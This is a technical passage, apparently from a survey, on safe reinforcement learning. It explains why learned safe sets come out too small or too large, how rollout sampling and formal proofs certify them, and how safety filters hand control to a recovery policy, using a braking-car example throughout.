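In a deterministic system that does not change, a recorded success stays valid, so the only reason to delete it is to save space. PI-SRL deletes the cases it has used least, and García and Fernández concede that this can discard valuable experience of unusual situations. The car might use the case for an emergency stop from 40 m only once in a thousand runs, but that case would be the most dangerous one to lose. It would be safer to delete a case whose close neighbours contain the same action.

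Stored successes become unreliable when the system changes. If worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m, and every stored success between 40 m and 50 m at that speed becomes a false-safe error. The agent should discard the affected runs or test them again, starting with those that had the least room to spare. Keeping only recent runs, as Rosolia and colleagues do with their two laps, handles gradual wear automatically but loses data on rare situations.

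Whether an agent should keep old records of dangerous states depends on what they record. A collision is a failure under any policy, so there is no reason to forget where it happened. MICE nevertheless keeps only states from the previous policy, so that the added cost matches where the agent currently goes. An agent that has avoided a hazard for a while therefore loses its record of it, and could repeat the cycle of forgetting and failing that Lipton and colleagues describe. States from which the agent later crashed are different, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. The agent should test these states again as its policy improves, preferably in a simulator, or it will keep avoiding states that have become safe for it.

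## Why the estimated set comes out too small

Estimates can also leave out states from which the agent could stay safe. Pessimistic methods such as Conservative Safety Critics do this deliberately to reduce failures. Other omissions come from noise, safety margins or a boundary with the wrong shape. All of these errors tend to last, because an agent that avoids a region gathers no evidence that the region is safe.

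### How avoidance confirms itself

Suppose the car's estimate allows only half the safe speed at each distance $d$ from the wall. The true limit is $v^2 \le 10d$, so the estimate is $v^2 \le 2.5d$, and at 40 m the car may travel at 10 m/s instead of 20. Braking at 1.25 m/s², a quarter of the brakes' maximum, is enough to stay inside this set. The car never crashes, but because it also never visits the state at 40 m and 20 m/s, the critic's score for that state is extrapolated from other states. Another million steps inside the set would add no training target for it.

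A false-safe error is easier to correct, because the crash it causes becomes training data. The half-speed rule causes no crash, so it would score perfectly if only failures were counted. The only sign of the error is that the car is slower, taking 12.6 seconds to stop at the wall when it starts 100 m away at the highest permitted speed, compared with 6.3 seconds under the true limit.

The set can also shrink during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) reports this for a planner based on LS3, which learns its safe set from trajectories that reached the goal. On the simplest of three navigation tasks, steering a point around a block, the agent earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. Its policy often missed the goal, and each failed trajectory counted against the states it had passed through, even if nothing dangerous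 had happened there. The set contracted, which made the goal harder to reach. After 50 updates the set was effectively empty and the agent stayed at its starting position.

One remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, discards the last 25 episodes if the normalised return falls below 0.5. With this change, the set grew during training, and 25 demonstrations were enough for the same task. The rule needs some successful demonstrations to fall back on. Because it selects episodes by return, it can also discard records of real constraint violations along with harmless misses.

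Penalties can start the same loop. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a poor policy that never explores risky regions with high rewards. They add learned information about safety to the agent's state so that it can be careful in some places and not others.

### When noise empties the set

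Under some kinds of noise, even a perfect estimate is empty. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank has no state with zero risk, and when a task has no end, accepting some risk may not help either. Suppose wind gusts have no upper limit, so that in every state, whatever the car does, it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of failing at the next step. At ten steps per second, its probability of surviving 28 hours is at most about 37%. Its probability of surviving forever is zero, so the set is empty even for a user who tolerates a 99% chance of eventual failure.

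A discounted failure critic obscures this problem by imposing an implicit time limit. Stating the limit explicitly is more transparent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to conservatively estimate the probability of staying safe over the next $H$ steps, though the user must still choose $H$. If the risk is exactly one in a million per step, the probability of staying safe is 99.9% for $H$ = 1,000.

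Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, compare states by how survival declines over time. Let $Z_t(s)$ be the probability that a given policy avoids failure for $t$ steps from $s$. It is 0 in a failed state, and elsewhere

$$Z_{t+1}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z_t(s')\big].$$

The step from $Z_t$ to $Z_{t+1}$ is a linear operation, like multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. For certain functions φ, called *eigenfunctions*, this operation only multiplies the function by a constant λ, its *eigenvalue*. The *dominant* eigenvalue is the largest one, and after many steps it determines the result:

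$$Z_t(s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\lambda^t,$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the long run, survival declines by the same factor λ per step from every state, so λ rates the policy as a whole. The dominant eigenfunction φ rates the individual states.

For example, suppose a car on a windy bridge is either in the middle of its lane or near the edge. At each step, a car in the middle stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. A car near the edge returns to the middle with probability 0.3, stays near the edge with probability 0.35 and crashes with probability 0.35. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.95, and φ is 1 in the middle and 0.5 at the edge. The chance of surviving 50 steps is 8.3% from the middle and 4.1% from the edge. Both chances tend to zero as the number of steps grows, but the chance from the middle remains about twice the chance from the edge.

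If the policy is certain to fail from a state within $n$ steps, applying the operation $n$ times gives 0, so φ must be 0 there, however large $n$ is. But φ only measures safety relative to the best state. A value of 0.5 means half as safe as that state, which could be a survival probability of 50% or 0.005%, depending on λ and the number of steps. Turning φ into a set still requires choosing a threshold, and the resulting set describes the current policy, not the best possible one.

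The agent can learn both quantities from transitions alone. It trains a network $\psi(s,a)$ and a single number λ so that $\psi(s',a')$ matches $\lambda\,\psi(s,a)$ on average, with a target of 0 when $s'$ is a failure. A second loss term keeps the highest score near 1, since a network that outputs 0 everywhere would otherwise fit perfectly. Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the matching condition, so the solution isn't unique. Jang and colleagues rely on the loss's similarity to *power iteration*, a standard algorithm that converges to the dominant pair, and report stable convergence in practice.

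EigenSafe was tested on four simulated tasks: a running robot that had to keep its body low, a hopping robot that had to keep its body high, a lunar lander, and a four-legged robot carrying a ball on a plate. In all four, it balanced reward and time to first failure better than two safe learning methods and plain soft actor-critic. It was also tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. An imitation policy proposed 50 actions at each step, and the arm took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. This worked better than imitating only the successful demonstrations. Taking the highest-scoring action worked less well, probably because that action was often unlike any in the data.

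These tests measured how policies behaved, not the size or accuracy of a set. Jang and colleagues add that the critic may overestimate safety early in training, depends on recorded failures, and can fail to distinguish safe regions from unfamiliar ones.

### Margins that add up

Planning for the worst case can make the set much smaller, though it does not empty the set if the noise has known limits. Suppose the car may travel up to 0.5 m more or less than expected in each step. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 steps, so a worst-case calculation adds 20 m to the stopping distance of 40 m. If the errors are independent and every value in that range is equally likely, three standard deviations of their sum come to only 5.5 m. The worst-case set leaves out every state at 20 m/s with between 45.5 m and 60 m of room, although the car would stop in time from almost any of them. Added allowances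 for worn brakes and the distance sensor may shrink the set further, as can formal verification.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, make such margins explicit. Each state has an unknown danger level $q$, which must stay at or below a limit $q_T$. The robot estimates $q$ with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at each state, with more uncertainty far from the measurements. Its cautious estimate is $u = \mu + \beta\sigma$. A new state $x$ is a candidate for the safe set if some known safe state $z$ satisfies

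$$u(z) + L\,d(x,z) + \epsilon \le q_T.$$

Here $d(x,z)$ is the distance between the two states, and ε allows for measurement noise. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the most that danger can rise per unit of distance. Suppose the limit is 4, $u(z)$ is 2, ε is 0.2 and $L$ is 3 per metre. The set can then extend 0.6 m beyond $z$. If an engineer doubles $L$ to be cautious, the set extends only 0.3 m.

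The method also requires that noise cannot carry the robot out of the set on the way to $x$, and that the robot can get back. In continuous spaces, it drops the requirement to get back and uses the Gaussian process directly, allowing for noise in where the robot arrives. Danger might also rise and fall between two safe states, so the method lowers the danger limit by $L\,d_{\max}/2$, where $d_{\max}$ is the longest step. With $L$ = 3 and $d_{\max}$ = 0.5 m, the limit drops from 4 to 3.25.

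These precautions can leave the robot with nowhere to go. Shinde and colleagues therefore offer a relaxation that multiplies β by 0.99 whenever the robot finds no new target, down to a minimum of 1.45. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, a state that only just passes at 1.45 has about a 7% chance of exceeding the limit. They compared both versions with an earlier method that ignores noise, using 425 simulated runs per method in which a ground robot had to reach a goal among hazards:

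| Method | Reached the goal | Exceeded the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Earlier method, relaxed β | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed β | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

The last column gives the share of runs in which the small set kept the robot safe but stopped it from reaching the goal. Relaxing β reduced this share by 21 percentage points, of which about 18 became successes and three became violations. The added violations are acceptable for a warehouse robot that might tip over a bottle, but perhaps not for a car. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a control-invariant safe set and that the distribution of the noise in its movements is known, so it is not strictly model-free.

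### Why moving the threshold is not enough

Loosening the threshold fixes an estimated set that is too small if the score is wrong by the same amount everywhere, but not if the boundary has the wrong shape. If the half-speed critic scores each state as $d - v^2/2.5$ and accepts scores of 0 or more, it rejects the state at 40 m and 20 m/s, which is safe but scores −120. Lowering the threshold to −120 admits that state, but also admits every state at 17 m/s or less, even those one metre from the wall.

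*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the shape of the loss matters when networks are trained to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value of systems with known equations. The standard method, DeepReach, penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can overestimate safety as often as it underestimates it. ConDR mainly penalises overestimates of safety and aims slightly below the true value.

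Any method can make fewer false-safe errors by rejecting more states, so Givens and colleagues adjusted each network's threshold until it missed at most 1% of the unsafe states, then compared the sizes of the unsafe sets. In a task with three state variables, where one aircraft has to avoid another that is pursuing it, the true unsafe set fills 8.63% of the state space. ConDR's set filled 8.82% and DeepReach's 9.00%, so ConDR rejected fewer safe states under the same limit on missed unsafe states. In a six-variable version, where the true unsafe set fills 7.36%, ConDR's set filled 7.63% and DeepReach's 7.60%, so ConDR had no advantage.

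The difference was much larger in flight. In the three-variable task, the aircraft flew straight until the network classified its state as unsafe, then switched to the network's evasive manoeuvre. ConDR had no collisions at its original threshold. DeepReach and a second baseline, MADR, reached zero collisions only with a stricter threshold, at which they intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. This is probably because a single threshold has to be strict enough for the states where the network's error is largest, which makes it too strict everywhere else. Volume also counts all states equally, whereas the number of interventions depends on the states the aircraft visits.

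A smaller estimated set is not always safer. When Givens and colleagues removed the loss terms that keep ConDR's estimate close to the true boundary, the network classified every state as unsafe, the same useless solution that Castellano and colleagues rule out with known-safe pairs. The network, which had learned nothing about which way to turn, then controlled the aircraft all the time, and 35% of flights ended in a collision, compared with 18% with no safety system.

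ConDR calculates its training loss from the equations of motion, which a model-free agent does not have. The experiment is therefore evidence that a badly shaped boundary is harmful, but does not show that an agent could learn a better one from transitions alone.

### Enlarging the set safely

The agent needs some reason to believe that a state is safe before it goes there. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), gets this reason from continuity. It starts from a few states known to be safe and uses a Lipschitz rule like the one above. It visits a new state only if it can reach the state safely and return. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. A safe region stays unknown if the agent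 would have to cross a dangerous strip to reach it.

In a simulation with real Martian terrain, a rover had to explore a 120 m by 70 m area without climbing slopes that were too steep or entering a crater it could not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. A version that measured the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could enlarge the safe set, was also safe but explored only a small part of the area. The agent therefore has to deliberately look for evidence near the boundary of the set. SafeMDP's theory assumes finitely many states and known, deterministic movements.

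Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, do not assume that the agent knows exactly how it moves. Their agent starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each action, and it takes an action only if all of them are safe. Data from inside the safe set make the model more precise, which enlarges the set and lets the agent collect more data. The process stops when neither the model nor the set can improve. They prove that the set cannot grow unless data from inside it give information about states outside it, which requires a continuity assumption. The half-speed car could brake fully from 10 m/s, learn that its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and infer that they deliver nearly the same at 11 m/s. The method expanded the set without violations on classic control tasks, but it assumes a deterministic system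 and an initial model whose predictions always include the true next state.

A set can also be small because the policy is poor. For the driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the state at 60 m and 20 m/s really is unsafe, and only a better policy can change that. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) update the policy to increase reward inside its safe set and reduce danger outside it. For a deterministic system with finitely many states and actions, and with exact calculations, they prove that the policy's safe set never shrinks and converges to the largest safe set. Reducing danger outside the set requires knowing what happens there, so a real car would need a simulator or records of earlier failures.

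An agent with no model and no simulator has to test the boundary in small steps, and the danger of these tests depends on the signal it receives. Suppose the half-speed car raises its speed at 40 m by 1 m/s at a time and brakes fully after each increase. It stops with 30 m to spare from 10 m/s, 17.5 m from 15 m/s, and 3.9 m from 19 m/s. An agent that receives a safety margin can detect that the margin is shrinking and stop the tests at 19 m/s. If it receives only a failure flag, every test up to 20 m/s gives the same result, and it gets no sign of the limit until it crashes at 21 m/s.

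## Measuring and certifying an estimated set

An evaluator cannot tell an accurate estimate from a conservative one by counting crashes, and so needs to know whether many individual states are actually safe, including states that the agent avoids. A grid calculation can determine this for systems with up to about four state variables. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) checked a learned set for a car with three state variables against a grid with 101 points per variable.

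Grid solutions can also be wrong. In a four-variable game where a robot has to avoid a person who tries to run into it, a grid solver classified 1,569 of 20,000 sampled states as safe even though its own policy failed from them. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report this in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* and attribute it to numerical errors where the safety value changes sharply.

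When a system has more variables, the evaluator samples states and simulates a policy from each one. Each simulated run is called a *rollout*. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) used rollouts to check learned sets for 15 systems with 2 to 13 state variables, but had a ground truth only for the seven systems with at most four. They sampled about half of their states from inside the estimated set and half from outside, which matters when the set is small. The estimated set for the trunk of a four-legged robot filled about 7% of the state space, so 10,000 uniformly sampled states would include only about 700 from inside it.

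### What a rollout can show

A rollout tests one policy for a limited time. If the policy fails, a better one might have avoided failure from the same state, and if it survives, it may fail after the rollout ends. To rule out later failure, the rollout must last longer than the policy could take to fail, or end in a state where the agent can safely remain. Forty steps are enough for a car braking fully from at most 20 m/s, but a car that creeps towards the wall can take far longer to hit it.

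A bad policy can also make an estimate look less conservative than it is. On an inverted pendulum, one of the baselines in *VertexCBF* produced an empty set in four of five training runs and a completely unsafe set in the fifth. None of the states it rejected counted as a false-unsafe error, because the policy derived from its critic failed from all of them. The baseline's false-unsafe rate was therefore zero, compared with 1.1% for the method that Derajić and colleagues propose, whose set covered 22% of the state space and was safe in the rollouts.

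The same difficulty affects critics learned by reinforcement learning. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, points out that a learned safety value may differ from the safety the learned policy achieves. A rollout reveals the difference but not whether the critic or the policy caused it. Keswani and colleagues add this caveat to their error rates, which depend on what the policy did after each classified action.

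### Four error rates from one test

Suppose an evaluator samples 10,000 states, of which 7,000 are safe. The estimate calls 6,500 of the 10,000 safe, and 130 of those are not. It has therefore accepted 6,370 safe states and rejected the other 630, together with 2,870 unsafe ones. These counts give four different error rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of the claimed set | 130 / 6,500 | 2.0% |
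| Share of unsafe states missed | 130 / 3,000 | 4.3% |
| Share of safe states lost | 630 / 7,000 | 9.0% |
| Safe share of the rejected states | 630 / 3,500 | 18.0% |

Derajić and colleagues report the first and last of these as false-safe and false-unsafe rates. Keswani and colleagues report the second and third. The false-safe rates for the humanoid robot in *λ-Reachability* also count missed unsafe states. A reader who compared 18% from one paper with 9% from another could conclude that one estimate was twice as conservative, even though both figures describe the same set.

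The first rate, the unsafe share of the claimed set, is the most relevant to a user of the set because it is the chance that an accepted state is unsafe. The second rate, the share of unsafe states that the estimate misses, depends heavily on which states the evaluator includes. Adding 10,000 obviously unsafe states, such as cars one metre from the wall at full speed, would lower the second rate from 4.3% to 1.0% if the estimate rejected them all, while the first rate would stay at 2.0%. Sampling equally from inside and outside the claimed set also distorts the second rate. With 5,000 states from each side, the estimate would miss 100 of 4,200 unsafe states, giving a rate of 2.4% unless the evaluator reweights the samples.

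In one task, Feng and colleagues started 100,000 rollouts from states that were safe by construction. Their critic correctly classified all of them as safe, but the learned policy failed 286 times. The evaluation counted those 286 starts as the only unsafe states, so the critic had missed 100% of the unsafe states, even though the failures made up only 0.3% of the claimed set. The share of missed unsafe states is undefined when a policy never fails, as happened on two of Keswani and colleagues' tasks. The unsafe share of the claimed set is undefined when that set is empty.

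Papers also name the errors inconsistently. Feng and colleagues use "false positive" for a state that the critic classifies as safe but from which the policy fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses the term in the same sense, but counts episodes instead of states. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search the claimed set for unsafe states and use "false negative" for a search that finds none although some remain. All three papers describe danger mistaken for safety, but "positive" means safe in the first two and unsafe in the third.

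An evaluator should also report the volume of the estimated set with its error rate, since an estimate that accepted only parked cars would have an error rate of 0 but almost no volume. Derajić and colleagues combine the two in a measure called *effective safe volume*. In the example, the estimate labels 65% of the sampled states safe and is correct for 98% of those, so its effective safe volume is 63.7%. To compare two critics fairly, an evaluator can hold one kind of error constant and compare the other, as Givens and colleagues did when they tested ConDR.

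### Raising the threshold above every failure

If rollouts find failures inside the estimated set, the simplest correction is a stricter threshold. Lin and Bansal set it to the highest value that the critic gives to any state from which its policy fails:

$$\delta = \max\{\,V(s) : \text{the policy fails from } s\,\}.$$

The corrected set contains only states with $V(s) > \delta$. The policy cannot fail from any of these states, because δ is defined so that no failing state has a value above it. The corrected set therefore lies inside the policy's safe set, and so inside the largest safe set, at least over the time horizon of the rollouts.

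Nobody can check every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate the threshold δ by sampling. They draw $N$ states from the current set and run the policy from each. If any runs fail, they raise δ to the highest value among the failed states and draw $N$ new states from the smaller set. They stop when a round has no failures, which usually took three or four rounds.

They demonstrated the correction on a car moving at constant speed that has to steer around a circular obstacle. With a deliberately undertrained critic, δ was 0.3728, and the correction removed the doomed states that the critic had accepted. With a fully trained critic, δ was −0.0016. The negative value means the critic was slightly too cautious, so the correction enlarged the set. For three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables in total, the correction removed 26% of the learned set. A check with a million new samples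 then found unsafe states at a rate of five in a million.

As with any single threshold, the worst error determines the boundary everywhere. The critic that overestimates the car's brakes scores each state as $d - v^2/15$. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, the highest score among states where full braking fails is about 13.3, which occurs at 20 m/s and just under 40 m from the wall. Raising the threshold to 13.3 makes the boundary correct at 20 m/s, but a car at 5 m/s, which can stop in 2.5 m, then has to stay 15 m from the wall.

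In the undertrained example, the failures clustered around one heading, but the correction shrank the set at every heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the errors were, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately. This increased the volume of the corrected set by 35%.

The corrected set also need not be control invariant. If the car with the overestimated brakes starts just over 40 m away at 20 m/s and brakes fully, its score falls below 13.3 after one step, although it still stops in time. The correction certifies that this policy is safe from every starting state in the set, but not that the agent stays in the set.

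### How many safe rollouts are enough

The sampling guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. Each state drawn at random from the set then has a chance below 1 − ε of passing its rollout, so $N$ independent states all pass with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $N$ is large enough that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta,$$

then a set this bad passes the test with a probability of at most β. An evaluator who sees no failures can say, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. Solving for the number of samples gives

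$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 299 states. For β = 10⁻¹⁰ it is 2,292, so near certainty requires less than eight times as many rollouts as 95% confidence, but reducing the unsafe fraction ε by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many. Lin and Bansal originally used a looser formula that required 75,683 samples for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, while the exact calculation gives 36,823.

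The final test has to use new states, because once an evaluator has raised the threshold above every failure in a sample, the remaining states in that sample pass automatically. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If an evaluator tests ten sets at 95% confidence and each is slightly too unsafe, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach 40%, though it is negligible with β = 10⁻¹⁰.

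Requiring no failures at all can be wasteful, since one bad state in a million may force the threshold up. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow $k$ failures among the $N$ rollouts. The condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

whose left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures when exactly a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, allowing one failure raises the required number of rollouts from 299 to 473. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction, a common method for putting error bounds on a model's outputs using held-out data, leads to the same condition.

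The rollouts can improve the critic as well as test it. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict the smallest margin reached in each rollout, giving overly cautious errors a thousandth of the weight of overly optimistic ones. They then certified the new set at 99.99% safety. The certified volume for the three cars rose only from 0.782 to 0.800. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the original critic had been too inaccurate for any threshold to pass, and retraining raised the certified volume from 0 to 0.19.

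### What the sampling guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over the states the evaluator draws. Suppose 1% of a set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a region near the boundary that makes up 5% of the set. A fifth of that region is then unsafe, and a car driven close to its limits may spend most of its time there. The evaluator could draw more states from that region, but the guarantee would then apply to the new mixture of states.

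The calculation also requires independent starting states, chosen freely from the set. A simulator that can start from any state provides them, but a physical car cannot start 41 m from a wall at 20 m/s. Taking 2,292 successive states from five drives does not provide independent states, because neighbouring states on the same drive succeed or fail together.

An agent that always starts from the same place can instead measure how often its trajectories leave the set. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, call this the *escape probability* and show that an observer can estimate it from sampled trajectories without knowing the environment or the policy. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. A standard bound gives about 18,400 trajectories for an estimate within one percentage point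 at 95% confidence. The estimate reflects the states the agent actually visits, but it gives little information about the parts of the set that the agent never enters, and leaving an estimated set is not the same as failing.

Both measurements apply only to the policy that the evaluator tested. If the agent keeps learning, the evaluator has to repeat the test after each update. At 2,292 rollouts per test, 1,000 updates require about 2.3 million rollouts.

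The guarantee also does not cover the safe states that the set leaves out. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a similar point about conformal prediction, where a set can contain a future sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of states the system can reach.

### Learned and verified volumes

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues applied the sampling test to several learned critics and found that a large estimated set can be poor evidence of a large safe set. For each critic they report the *learned volume*, the share of the state space classified as safe, and the *verified volume*, the share that remains after they raise the threshold until, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, at most 1% of the set is unsafe.

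Their own method works backwards from the end of a fixed time horizon, as a grid calculation does, but with neural networks. To find good actions, it simulates the highest and lowest setting of each control from a sampled state and compares the critic's values for the resulting states. A policy network then learns to imitate the better choices. The method divides the horizon into windows and trains separate networks for each. Before moving to an earlier window, it corrects the critic using rollouts. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, so an agent that learns only by acting could not use it.

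The comparison includes DeepReachMPC, a version of DeepReach that also learns from planned trajectories, and a reinforcement learning baseline for each task. In the first task, a quadrotor with 13 state variables must pass through a gate while keeping its speeds within limits. In the second, two cars with ten state variables in total must pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road and reach their goals. The baseline for this task is the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues.

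| Task and states tested | DeepReachMPC, learned → verified | Reinforcement learning, learned → verified | Gradient-free method, learned → verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, all states | 2.06% → 0% | 67.67% → 0% | 3.73% → 3.65% |
| Two cars, typical starting states | 0% → 0% | 99.97% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Two cars, all states | 0.67% → 0% | 13.19% → 0% | 4.99% → 3.76% |

The reinforcement learning critic for the quadrotor classified two thirds of all states as safe, but its policy failed in every rollout, so every state in its set was unsafe under that policy. The paper lists the critic's false-positive rate as 67.67% because it divides by the number of failing states rather than by the size of the estimated set. This choice also makes the new method look better. Its false-positive rate was 0.14%, but between 3% and 4% of the states in its learned set were unsafe, because unsafe states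 are so common in this task.

A verified volume of 3.65% is small, but the true safe set may be small too. Feng and colleagues explain that gravity makes the system certain to exceed the vertical speed limit from most random starting states. Their policy succeeded from 4.8% of states, compared with 2.1% for a carefully tuned planner. Without a ground truth, nobody knows how many of the remaining states a better policy could keep safe. The critic also rejected about a fifth of the states from which its own policy succeeded.

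The test shows that a learned volume without rollouts is not evidence of safety. It does not show that reinforcement learning critics are useless in general, because it covers only one baseline on each of two hard tasks, and a failed verification may reflect a poor policy as much as a poor critic.

### Proving that a set is safe

"Verified" in these results means that random tests found few enough failures. A formal proof has to cover every state in the set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, do this for a critic that scores states and actions together. With signs reversed so that a score of 0 or more means safe, the critic has to meet two conditions wherever $Q(s,a) \ge 0$:

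1. *Constraint satisfaction*: the state $s$ has not failed.
2. *Forward invariance*: the next state $s' = f(s,a)$ has some action $a'$ with $Q(s',a') \ge 0$.

These are the requirements for a control-invariant set without failures, applied to state-action pairs. They do not involve discounting, so a critic trained with a discounted target can meet them if its errors happen to be harmless or further training removes them.

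To check the conditions, Li and colleagues use networks made of units that output either 0 or their input. Such a network is linear for any fixed set of active units. An optimisation program can therefore search all combinations of active units for a state and action that violate a condition. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the conditions hold everywhere in the tested range. For the second condition, the program checks only the action that a trained policy would take in the next state. Passing this check proves that an acceptable action exists, but the program may reject a valid set if the policy chooses an unacceptable action when an acceptable one exists.

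A newly trained critic usually fails this check, so training alternates with a search for counterexamples. If the critic accepts a failed state, the next update lowers that state's score. If it accepts an action that leads to a state with no accepted action, the update lowers the score of that action and raises the best score in the next state. Fast approximate searches find most counterexamples. Once they find no more, the slow exact program is run, and any counterexample it finds is used in further training.

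A critic that rejects every state has no counterexamples, so this loop can end with an empty set. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), on which the method builds, reports that sets tend to shrink during such training for this reason. Li and colleagues change the network's architecture to address this. Over a short time step, the effect of an action on the safety value is roughly the action multiplied by a sensitivity that depends on the state. Ordinary networks represent such products poorly, so the new critic has one branch for the state and another for the state and action, and multiplies their outputs.

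They tested it on four control tasks: two with points that accelerate in one or two dimensions, one with a steered vehicle, and one with a robot arm. Its verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69. An ordinary network with more than twice as many parameters ended with a verified size of 0 in every task, and in two of them its set was already empty before the exact check. The new network still lost 10% to 33% of its set between the end of fine-tuning and the final proof. In the simplest task, where a ground truth was available, the verified set was visibly smaller than the largest safe set.

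Li and colleagues call the filter model-free because it needs only $Q(s,a)$ to evaluate an action. But the second condition contains $f(s,a)$, so the proof requires the dynamics. Recorded transitions cover only some of the states and actions, so an agent without a model could not use them to verify its own critic, though it could use a critic that someone else has verified.

### Proofs about a learned model

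One way around this is to use learned dynamics in the proof. Clement and colleagues train one network to predict the next state under a fixed backup policy and another to score states, then prove that the two networks together satisfy the same two conditions. The result holds for the real system only if the learned dynamics match the true ones throughout the certified set.

Clement and colleagues' main contribution is a better search for counterexamples. Older methods look for individual violations near a starting guess and can miss whole regions elsewhere. The new method uses decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, identifies the boxes where violations are common, and draws training examples from them. They measured how many of the states from which the backup policy survived 100 steps were in the certified set. For a robot arm with six state variables, this share rose from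 49% to 70%, and the average time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. On a small racing car, the older method reached the 150-minute time limit without a certificate, while the new one certified 62% of such states. For a pole balanced on a cart, the share stayed at about 45%, because boxes fit the curved boundary of its safe set badly.

These are still small problems, with critics of two hidden layers of 32 units and systems of at most six state variables. Feng and colleagues applied their sampling test to a quadrotor with 13. Clement and colleagues suggest that the second condition could allow for errors in the learned dynamics if it required the predicted next state to clear the boundary by a margin. The margin would have to exceed the effect of the largest prediction error anywhere in the set. An agent with only recorded transitions can estimate that error but cannot prove a bound on it,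 and a larger margin would shrink the certified set further.

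## Using the estimated set to choose actions and train policies

An estimated safe set prevents failures only if it changes what the agent does. The agent can hand control to a recovery policy near the set's boundary, change each unsafe action just enough to make it safe, or train its policy to stay in the set on its own. The same error in the estimate has different effects in each case, and some errors are much easier to notice than others.

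### Switching to a recovery policy

A *safety filter* is a rule that replaces a proposed action when the critic scores it as unsafe. The simplest filter uses two policies: a task policy that pursues reward and a *recovery policy* that only tries to avoid failure. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores this action in the current state.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the recovery policy's action.

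The recovery policy can be a trained network or a hand-written controller like PI-SRL's baseline. SQRL's action masking picks another action sampled from the task policy, so it doesn't need a recovery policy.

Suppose the car's task policy never brakes and its recovery policy brakes fully. With the exact boundary, $v^2 \le 10d$, the recovery policy takes control 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and stops the car just in time. With the false-safe rule $v^2 \le 15d$, it takes control at about 27 m, and the car hits the wall at 11.5 m/s after 1.7 seconds of full braking. A poor recovery policy produces the same pattern of a late intervention followed by a failure. Replaying the run in a simulator with an earlier takeover helps distinguish the two causes. If the car then stops in time, the boundary was wrong.

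The false-unsafe rule $v^2 \le 2.5d$ triggers the first takeover at 160 m. One step of full braking slows the car more than this rule requires, so the task policy regains control and the car coasts for three steps until the next takeover. The car keeps alternating between braking and coasting all the way to the wall. The exact boundary avoids this because full braking is only just enough to keep the car in the set.

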